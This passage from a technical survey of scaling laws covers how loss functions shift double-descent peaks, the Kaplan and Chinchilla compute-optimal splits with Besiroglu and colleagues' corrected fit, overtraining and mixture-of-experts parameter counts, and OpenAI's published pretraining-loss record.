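Sun and colleagues also tried to explain why some shapes generalize better by measuring how strongly a trained network's output reacts to small changes in its input. In minimum-norm linear regression, this sensitivity equals the sum of the squared fitted weights, and fitted noise raises the sensitivity and the excess error by exactly the same amount. In their transformers with 10 million parameters or more, shapes with a lower loss were also less sensitive, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at each budget. They found no such relation at 1 and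 1.6 million parameters. The correlation at larger budgets fits the idea that good shapes amplify less noise, but the experiment did not vary the noise separately. For the best network at each budget, N alone predicted the loss better than sensitivity did.

### Whether the best shape changes with the amount of data

The formula of Liu and colleagues adds the data term separately from the width and depth terms, so it assumes that the best shape at a given N is the same for every n. Raising the whole sum to a power, as Videau and colleagues did to fit their language models, would not change the best shape, because the shape that minimizes a sum also minimizes any increasing function of it.

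In the theorems for smooth targets, by contrast, the estimation term is about NL/n, so at fixed N a larger dataset favours more layers. But when n grows in proportion to N, that term depends only on L, and the best depth should fall as the network gets larger. Sun and colleagues increased the data in proportion to N, starting at 1 million parameters, and found that the best depth rose. Their result counts against using the theoretical balance as a literal guide to shape, though the estimation term is only an upper bound.

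Their design also leaves open what caused the rise. Because n and N grew together, the exponent of 0.46 could reflect more parameters, more text or both. Fahim and Karim also gave their larger networks more text, and they did not repeat any equal-N comparison with a different amount of text. One hint that the amount of data can change the ranking of architectures comes from the translation experiments of Bansal and colleagues, where a single-part transformer did better than the standard two-part one on small datasets and worse on large ones. A direct test would train the same set of shapes at one N on several amounts of text and tune the learning rate for each depth. Liu and colleagues suggest further study of how width, depth and dataset size interact, especially in small models.

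## How the loss function changes the trade-off

A developer may train a network with one loss and score it with another, such as the error rate, and both affect the trade-off between samples and parameters. The training loss determines when the network has fitted its data, and so where the test error peaks. The scoring loss determines how quickly the measured error falls as samples or parameters increase, and sometimes whether it falls at all.

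### When each training loss reaches its minimum

Four invented examples show how the training losses differ. Two have input 0 and label −1, and the other two have inputs 1 and 10 and label +1. The model is a single linear unit with one weight and one bias, and it predicts the sign of its output z.

Squared error is zero only if every output equals its label. No straight line passes through all these points, and the line with the least squared error is z = 0.16x − 0.43. At x = 1 this gives −0.27, which has the wrong sign. A steeper line would classify this case correctly, but its output at x = 10 would be far above 1, and squared error penalizes outputs that are too high even when their sign is right. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not correct the error, so this two-parameter network is parameter-limited.

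Hinge loss is zero for any point on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. For x = 0, 1 and 10 with labels −1, 1 and 1, the line z = 2x − 1 gives −1, 1 and 19, so the loss and its gradient are both zero and training stops.

Cross-entropy for two classes, also called logistic loss, is ln(1 + e^(−yz)). The loss is 0.31 when the margin yz is 1 and 0.00005 when it is 10. It never reaches zero, so even after the model classifies every training example correctly, training keeps lowering the loss by making the weights larger. In linear models, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin.

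With hinge loss or cross-entropy, then, two parameters are enough for these four cases, while an exact fit under squared loss takes a third.

### The peak in two-class problems

In *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020) calculated how the choice between squared and logistic loss moves the peak in test error. They trained linear classifiers with each loss on n samples with N normally distributed features and compared their error rates. Their results are exact in the limit of large n and N.

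With squared loss the peak is always at n = N, where the classifier does no better than guessing. Suppose the two classes are round clouds of points with unit variance, centred at a distance s on either side of the origin. The error rate is then

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\right),\qquad \rho^2=\begin{cases}\dfrac{N^2+s^2n^2}{s^2\,n\,(N-n)} & n<N\\[3mm] \dfrac{N}{n-N}\cdot\dfrac{1+s^2}{s^2} & n>N\end{cases}$$

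where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With s = 2 and 1,000 features, the formula gives:

| Samples, n | 100 | 300 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 15.5% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 28.8% | 50% | 29.3% | 9.1% | 3.0% |

The error at 300 samples is lower than at any larger number up to about 1,770. The best possible error rate is 2.3 percent.

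With logistic loss, the peak is where a linear classifier can only just separate the two classes. Separating them requires only the right signs, which is easier than matching n labels exactly. The number of features N at the peak is therefore always below n/2, and it depends on the strength of the signal. With 1,000 features, the logistic peak lies above 2,000 samples, well past the squared-loss peak.

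In the examples that Kini and Thrampoulidis plotted, the two losses gave almost the same error for networks below the logistic threshold, and logistic loss always gave lower error when N exceeded n. Logistic loss was also less sensitive to the choice of N. Logistic loss had the lower minimum error in one setting where later features added less signal, but squared loss did when the signal was concentrated more heavily in the first features.

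### Ten classes and two thresholds

The gap between the losses widens with the number of classes, K. A classifier usually has one output per class, and zero squared loss requires all K outputs to match their targets for every sample. If the network is linear, this is K separate regressions with N/K weights each. The test error of each regression peaks at N/K = n, so the test error of the whole network peaks at N = K·n.

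In *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) found the same threshold in small ReLU networks trained with squared loss. With cross-entropy, the test loss peaked near N = n, which agreed with an earlier observation by Sam Greydanus.

Take K = 10 classes, n = 10,000 samples and a network with 50,000 parameters:

| | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
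|---|---|---|
| Peak near | N = 100,000 | N = 10,000 |
| The 50,000-parameter network | too small to fit every output | large enough to fit every label |
| Doubling the samples | moves the peak to 200,000, further away | moves the peak to 20,000, closer |
| Doubling the parameters | puts the network on the peak | moves the network further past the peak |

Under squared loss, a linear network with 50,000 parameters (5,000 weights per output), trained on 10,000 samples with noise of variance σ², has an estimation error of about σ² per output. Increasing the samples to 15,000 halves this error, while increasing the parameters to 75,000 triples it if the extra inputs carry no signal. Under cross-entropy, the same network is on the other side of its error peak, so adding samples can increase the error as n approaches 50,000.

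The threshold for squared loss is better explained than the one for cross-entropy. Singh and colleagues related the peak to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction of the weights. They proved a lower bound on the test loss that grows as the smallest nonzero curvature shrinks, much as noise in linear regression causes larger errors in directions where the data vary little. For squared loss, the number of curved directions is at most the smaller of N and K·n, and the smallest nonzero curvature approaches zero where the two are equal.

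The same count for cross-entropy would put the peak near (K − 1)·n, but they found it near N = n, where the whole Hessian shrank to zero. One reason is that cross-entropy becomes flat once the network assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct class. The shrinking Hessian describes the peak but doesn't explain why it occurs at n. They also had to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which limited them to small networks. Kini and Thrampoulidis's threshold below n/2 is another reason to treat N = n as only a rough guide for cross-entropy.

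### Hinge loss and cross-entropy on random and real labels

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) measured the threshold for two-class networks directly. They trained a network on random inputs with random labels, starting with one wide enough to fit every sample, then narrowed it until training could no longer classify them all correctly.

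The smallest network that succeeded had a similar number of parameters with a squared hinge loss as with cross-entropy. This number grew in proportion to n and hardly depended on depth. With the hinge loss, networks of about 8,000 parameters succeeded up to a limit between 2.8 and 2.9 samples per parameter, so the threshold was near N = 0.35n.

The proposed explanation for the hinge loss concerns the points where training could get stuck. Only samples that miss the margin contribute to the loss, and each can block at most one direction of downhill movement in the weights. In ReLU networks about half of the remaining directions lead downhill, although kinks in the ReLU function can block some of these too. If N is more than about four times n, there are too few samples to block every downhill direction, so training continues until the loss is zero. The argument isn't a full proof, and the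 measured threshold is far below 4n.

For cross-entropy, the measured threshold depended on training time. After short runs on large datasets, Geiger and colleagues found no network size that fitted every sample, and the proportional relationship appeared only after about a million steps. In practice, developers stop cross-entropy training after a finite time, so the threshold is less sharp.

The companion study, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019), connected the threshold to test error. It used the same odd-or-even digit task, network depth and squared hinge loss as *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, but with three dataset sizes. At each size the final test error peaked at the threshold, and dividing N by each dataset's threshold lined up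 the peaks. Here too, early stopping removed the peak.

Fitting the real labels also took far fewer parameters than fitting random ones, and the threshold grew more slowly than n. Doubling the data with real labels therefore moves the peak to a network less than twice as large. Neither study tested cross-entropy on real digits, so they don't show whether the two losses would still have similar thresholds on that data.

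The choice of training loss often makes little difference to accuracy away from the peak. Geiger and colleagues retrained a strong CIFAR-10 image classifier with hinge loss and got error rates of 3.61, 3.65 and 3.82 percent in three runs, compared with 3.72 percent for cross-entropy. In 2020 Hui and Belkin found that squared loss did better than cross-entropy in most of their language and speech experiments, while cross-entropy had a slight advantage on images. These comparisons used established networks and datasets, so they give little evidence about networks close to the threshold.

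### Test loss and error rate can move in opposite directions

The choice of scoring loss matters even for a single trained network. Suppose a network classifies 100 test cases, first with few parameters and then with more:

| | Correct cases | Probability given to the right class in correct cases | Wrong cases | Probability given to the right class in wrong cases | Error rate | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
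| Before | 80 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.42 |
| After | 90 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.93 |

The numbers are invented, but the cause is a real property of cross-entropy. Multiplying all outputs by ten leaves every predicted class unchanged and makes every prediction more confident. Once the network classifies every training case correctly, this lowers the training loss, but it sharply raises the loss on each remaining mistake in new data. In this example, a developer would conclude from the test loss that the extra parameters did harm, and from the error rate that they helped.

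Singh and colleagues measured a milder version of this difference, in which test loss and error rate both rose. When they trained a network with one hidden layer on cross-entropy for 40,000 epochs, its test loss grew enormously near N = n, but its error rate had only a slight peak.

### How fast error falls depends on the score

Even when all the scores improve with more data, they improve at different rates. The simplest example is a method that estimates the probabilities of V outcomes by counting how often each occurs in n samples. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) uses this method as a baseline for language-like tasks.

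If an outcome has probability π, its observed frequency has variance π(1 − π)/n. The squared error therefore falls as 1/n. The typical absolute difference is the square root of the variance, so it falls as 1/√n, as Hestness and colleagues had already calculated. For cross-entropy, Barkeshli and colleagues expanded the logarithm around the true probabilities and found

$$\text{excess cross-entropy} \approx \frac{V-1}{2n}$$

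For ten equally likely outcomes, this gives:

| Samples, n | Sum of absolute differences | Average squared difference | Excess cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.00009 | 0.0045 |
| 4,000 | 0.038 | 0.00002 | 0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 0.0076 | 0.0000009 | 0.000045 |

Halving the absolute difference takes four times as many samples, while halving either of the other two scores takes twice as many. The method and data are the same in every column, so an exponent for n is hard to interpret unless the researcher also names the score.

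The ten probabilities must add up to 1, so the method has N = V − 1 free parameters, and its excess cross-entropy is N/(2n). The corresponding figure in linear regression is σ²N/n. With plentiful data, both losses therefore give an estimation error proportional to N/n, with different constants.

Trained networks need not follow this baseline. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a graph, where the next step depends only on the current position and counting transitions is the obvious method. On a graph with about 8,000 nodes, the fitted exponent for n averaged 0.75, a slower decline than counting gives. On one with 50,000 nodes it averaged 1.36, although the error from counting can't fall faster than 1/n once data are plentiful. Exponents fitted over a limited range of n can thus be above or below the long-run value.

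### Scoring by the largest error

The scores so far average the error over new cases. In *An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2018) argued that deep networks should instead be scored by their largest error at any possible input.

One reason to limit a network's largest error instead of its average error comes from targets built out of simpler functions. Suppose a deep network approximates the target f(f₁, f₂) with P(P₁, P₂). The outer part P receives the outputs of P₁ and P₂, which differ slightly from those of f₁ and f₂. P's average error depends on which inputs are common, so it can be small on the outputs of f₁ and f₂ but large on those of P₁ and P₂. A limit on the largest error holds for every input, so it still applies when P receives the outputs of P₁ and P₂. If each of the three parts is within 0.01 of the function it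 approximates everywhere, and f changes by at most twice the change in either input, the whole network is within 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05 of the target.

Under this score, the usual division of the error into approximation and estimation no longer works, and neither does the balance that gave the best N for a given n. Mhaskar and Poggio instead proved that a suitable network can fit every training value exactly and still have a largest error of at most

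$$c\,(\epsilon + E)$$

where ε is the largest noise in any training value, E is roughly the best error that a network of about this size can reach, and c is a constant. The number of parameters it needs depends on the distance between the two closest training inputs. When the inputs are evenly spread, this number is proportional to n. If two inputs in a two-dimensional problem lie ten times closer together than the rest, the theorem requires about 100 times as many parameters.

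Extra samples help much less when the loss is the maximum error than when it is the average error. Noise cancels out in the average as n grows, but a network that fits a noisy training value exactly is still wrong by the full amount of the noise at that input. If the noise is normally distributed, its largest value even grows slowly with n. Mhaskar and Poggio had in mind data with small errors, such as the output of a numerical calculation. Samples help mainly by filling gaps between training inputs, because in a related theorem the bound on the error at a new input grows with its distance from the nearest training input.

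The theorems apply to units with periodic activation functions, and they show that a good network exists but not that gradient descent finds it. The exact fit also requires additional information about the target unless the training inputs cover the whole range.

### Losses for survival data

Losses outside ordinary regression and classification can behave differently again. Survival models predict how long it takes until an event such as death, and for many patients the data show only that the event had not happened by the end of the study. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, trained four kinds of survival network at many widths on simulated patients, without regularization. Each kind has its own loss:

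| Model | Treatment of time | Test loss in the largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | continuous | falls again clearly after a peak |
| DeepSurv | continuous | falls again slightly after a peak |
| Nnet-Survival | intervals | rises sharply |
| N-MTLR | intervals | rises |

Even for PC-Hazard, where the loss fell a second time, it never dropped below its first minimum, which came at a small width. Adding parameters past that minimum therefore raised the loss in all four cases.

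Liu and colleagues proved that, as with cross-entropy, none of the four losses can reach its lowest value with finite weights. This shared property cannot explain why the curves differ. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that the curves differ because of how evenly the gradients shrink as the training loss approaches its minimum. The models also differ in their outputs, so the simulations do not isolate the effect of the loss. Each network was scored by its own loss, so overconfident predictions may account for part of the rise. A score based only on the order in which patients die might give different results.

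### Claims that hold for every loss

Some claims about samples and parameters hold for any loss, as long as training and scoring use the same one. No amount of data can lower the error below that of the best network in the family, and enlarging the family never raises that minimum. If the two losses differ, even unlimited data may not reach the minimum. In the four-case example, training on unlimited data with squared loss leaves an error rate of 25 percent, although another setting of the same two parameters classifies every case correctly.

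Adding samples to a dataset never lowers the interpolation threshold, because any weights that fit the larger dataset also fit the smaller one. Extra data can therefore push a network that was past the peak in test error back towards it, under any loss that has such a peak. The loss affects where the peak is, how high it is, and whether large networks end up better than the best small one.

The 1 percent comparison can also depend on which score is used. If one score always rises and falls with another, as an error does with its square, the comparison gives the same answer for both about whether samples or parameters help more, even though their exponents differ. Cross-entropy and the error rate don't always rise and fall together, so a network can be data-limited by one measure and parameter-limited by the other.

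## Language models under a compute budget: sweeps and what developers do

Even with more text than a network can train on, a developer has to trade training data against parameters, because both use computing time. Every training token passes through every parameter, so on the same budget a network with twice as many parameters can process half as many tokens.

### Six operations per parameter and token

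For each token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so computing the network's output takes about 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how the loss changes with each weight, which takes about 4N more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimated the computation C for a run on D tokens as

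$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

Here D is the number of tokens processed, which equals n only when training makes a single pass over the data. The formula omits some of the computation in the attention and output layers, but a fuller count for networks with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters gave totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

Training a network with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. At that budget the product of parameters (N) and tokens (D) is fixed, so 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The question is whether that exchange lowers the loss.

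### Kaplan and colleagues: most of the budget to parameters

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each. That is about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset. They then fitted the loss as a function of N and the number of steps S:

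$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{6.5\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2{,}100}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

For a billion parameters and 250,000 steps with large batches, the first term is 2.35 and the second 0.03. One percent more parameters would lower the loss by about 0.0018, and 1 percent more steps would lower it by 0.0002. By this formula, almost all additional computation should go into parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also allowed for larger batches, which are more efficient at low loss but use more tokens per step. They then found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, the best model would have 5.4 times the parameters and train on 1.9 times the tokens.

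They separately estimated that a network with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 unique tokens to avoid overfitting, or about 23 billion for a billion parameters.

Over the next two years, developers enlarged their networks much faster than their training sets. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla: equal growth

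At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each network size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each amount of computation. The best N grew as C^0.50.
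- They fixed nine budgets, trained several sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The best N grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

The formula is the additive one from the opening section with a constant floor:

$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The floor is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. The data term combines estimation and optimization error, because in a single pass each additional token adds both new data and more training.

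To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter network, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as was used to train Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.08 nats per token lower than Gopher's.

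Chinchilla also used an improved version of the Adam training algorithm and stored its weights more precisely during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split between parameters and training data. In a smaller, cleaner test with 10²¹ operations per network, a network with 2.80 billion parameters beat one with 4.74 billion. The first was near the size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and the second was near the size given by Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

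Chinchilla also trained on some of its data more than once, covering Wikipedia 3.4 times and the largest web collection 1.24 times. Based on the published proportions, about 9 percent of the 1.4 trillion training tokens were repeats.

### Deriving the best split

Call the parameter term A/N^a and the data term B/D^b. Because a fixed budget trades 1 percent of one for 1 percent of the other, the best split is where the 1 percent comparison from the opening section comes out even:

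$$\frac{a\,A}{N^a} = \frac{b\,B}{D^b}$$

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{C}{6N^*}$$

N\* grows as C^(b/(a+b)), so a larger data exponent b puts more of any extra computation into parameters. When b is large, the data term of the loss shrinks quickly, so a small increase in tokens keeps it in proportion to the parameter term and leaves most of the budget for N. Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation is therefore consistent with their exponents, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two seem at first to conflict, since the loss falls faster with data than with parameters.

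### The error in the published fit

With Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the published constants imply that the best network has about 32 billion parameters and is trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly what their other two methods recommended.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the conflict to the fitting procedure. They recovered the size, computation and loss of 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. The result was

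$$\text{loss} = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2{,}085}{D^{0.366}}$$

One cause, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed, was that they had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The other cause was that they had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

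The early stop also explains why the published range for the exponent of N\* was implausibly narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

With the corrected constants, the best network for Chinchilla's budget has 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind chose. The table shows other ways to spend the same budget:

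| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Saved by 1% more N | Saved by 1% more D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 | 0.00046 | 0.00017 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.104 | 0.058 | 1.979 | 0.00036 | 0.00021 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 0.00028 | 0.00028 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 0.064 | 0.097 | 1.978 | 0.00022 | 0.00035 |
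| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 | 0.00018 | 0.00046 |

For a fixed amount of computation, the loss changes little near the best network size. A network twice that size has a loss only 0.004 higher, and the best split between parameters and training samples could reach the same loss with 14 percent less computation. At four times the best size, roughly Gopher's position, the best split would need a little over half the computation to match the loss.

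In the corrected fit, the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B's estimated value, because different combinations of B and b describe the runs almost equally well. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other runs with similar computation. Videau and colleagues later found that the additive formula is inaccurate in the same region, where data and parameters are most out of balance.

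### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues offered two explanations. One concerns the learning rate, the size of each training step, which developers usually lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every network and measured losses part-way through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than complete short runs would have reached, so loss appeared to fall more steeply with extra steps than it does. In the formula for N\*, a steeper data term shifts the budget towards parameters.

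The other explanation is the size of the networks. Many of those that Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million. The best N does not follow an exact power law, so extrapolating a power law fitted to small networks gives the wrong size for large ones.

The best N for a given C also depends on how parameters and operations are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of N, and left the final scoring of the vocabulary out of C. These omissions hardly matter for a large network. But a network with two layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters by their count, and scoring 50,257 possible tokens takes about 16 times as many operations as the rest of its forward pass. Training a small network therefore takes far more than 6ND operations,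 and most of the extra operations grow with width rather than N. Including them would favour larger networks at small budgets, so the best N would rise less steeply with C.

Tomer Porian and colleagues tested these explanations in 2024. They brought the two rules into agreement by counting the final layer's computation, changing the warm-up at the start of training and tuning the settings separately for each model size. They also found that lowering the learning rate carefully at the end was not essential, which weakens Hoffmann and colleagues' first explanation.

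### Estimates from 2026

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to newly trained transformers with a newer training algorithm, Muon, and filtered web text. Their budgets ran from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table compares the fits, with the best number of tokens per parameter calculated from C = 6ND:

| Fit | Floor | A | a | B | b | Best N grows as | Tokens per parameter at 10¹⁹ operations | At 5.9 × 10²³ |
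|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published (unrounded) | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | C^0.46 | 23 | 59 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | C^0.51 | 24 | 18 |
| Schwethelm and colleagues' standard transformer | 1.56 | 58 | 0.251 | 150 | 0.267 | C^0.52 | 14 | 10 |

The two Chinchilla fits agree almost perfectly at 10¹⁹ operations, within the range of the experiments. They differ by a factor of three at the scale of Chinchilla, about 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. The bottom-right figure extrapolates about 27,000 times beyond the data, so it deserves little trust. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that their runs only loosely determine A and B, because D falls whenever N rises under a fixed budget.

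Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) searched directly for the best network size in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, which tested whether synthetic data helps training. Depending on the mix of training data, the best network had 179 to 186 million parameters at 10¹⁸ operations and 438 to 561 million at 9 × 10¹⁸. The best size therefore grew roughly as N ∝ C^0.4 to C^0.5, which again means parameters and tokens grew at close to equal rates, but with only about 4 to 8 tokens per parameter.

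The exponent has held up better than the figure of 20. One likely reason is that the best ratio depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. Neither 2026 study varied the data and the training algorithm separately to see which lowered the ratio.

### Why developers train past the best split

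The formula for N\* counts only the cost of training. Once the network is in use, every token it processes costs about 2N operations, so a smaller network is cheaper for as long as people use it. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives the number of tokens that smaller networks would need to match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter one:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Operations per token in use |
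|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 31 × 10²³ | 0.35 × 10¹¹ |

Halving the network from 70 to 35 billion parameters raises training compute by 30 percent. The smaller network saves that much compute once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. Ten million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in 25 days. Halving the network again requires 29 trillion training tokens and saves compute overall only after about another 66 trillion tokens of use. More data cannot reduce the parameter term, so each further halving requires a much larger increase in data than the one before.

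Stern and colleagues observe that developers rarely train deployed networks at the Chinchilla ratio for this reason. They trained one of their own networks, with 881 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens, which is 57 tokens per parameter and about 12 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. Published figures for large models show the same change over time:

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
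|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022 | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta, 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

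Meta reported in 2024 that its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was approximately compute-optimal according to its own sweeps, and that it had deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their current leading models, so outsiders cannot calculate their ratios of training tokens to parameters.

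### Total and active parameters

In many recent networks, the total parameter count N no longer determines how much computation training takes for a given D. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. N includes all the experts, but a single token passes through only some of the weights, called the active parameters. Training computation is therefore about 6 × active parameters × D.

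| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 |

Both models look close to the Chinchilla ratio by total parameters but heavily overtrained by active parameters. Neither comparison is sound, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense networks, in which every token uses every weight. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, although it has more total parameters.

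Adding experts without raising the active count leaves the computation per token unchanged, so the extra parameters need more memory but don't reduce the number of tokens a compute budget allows. However, each expert then processes fewer tokens. On average, a parameter of DeepSeek-V3 is used for only about 1 token in 18. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues in which the benefit of extra experts shrank as networks grew. That study kept the number of training tokens fixed, so it may have underestimated the benefit.

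A looped transformer, by contrast, uses more computation than its parameter count suggests, because it sends each token through the same block of layers several times. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the loss of such networks by counting each looped parameter as r^0.46 ordinary ones, where r is the number of passes. With four passes, a looped network of 410 million parameters had about the same loss as a standard one of 580 million, but took as much computation to train as a standard one of a billion.

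### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The sweeps predict how the loss should fall as a developer adds computation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published that November by OpenAI's chief scientist, shows how it has fallen in practice. The paper reports the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained on text but have not gone through the later stages of training. It gives each loss as log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy per token.

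The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct token a typical (geometric average) probability of 37 percent. At a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, that probability is 47 percent.

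In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to loss against release date for the 13 models in the record (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and the best split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.18), so ten times the computation removes about a third of it. Starting from an excess of 0.157 at Chinchilla's budget, three successive tenfold increases would lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the yearly improvement should shrink. An acceleration means that computation grew much faster than before, or that better data,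 architectures or training methods improved the constants.

The fast stretch also has a less dramatic possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and computing capacity within a few months. This would make the fast stretch partly a one-time catch-up, and it fits the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established.

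In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes two weaknesses in the measurements: the test set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even when the model's ability to predict the text doesn't. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact but does not rule it out.

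### What a loss record leaves out

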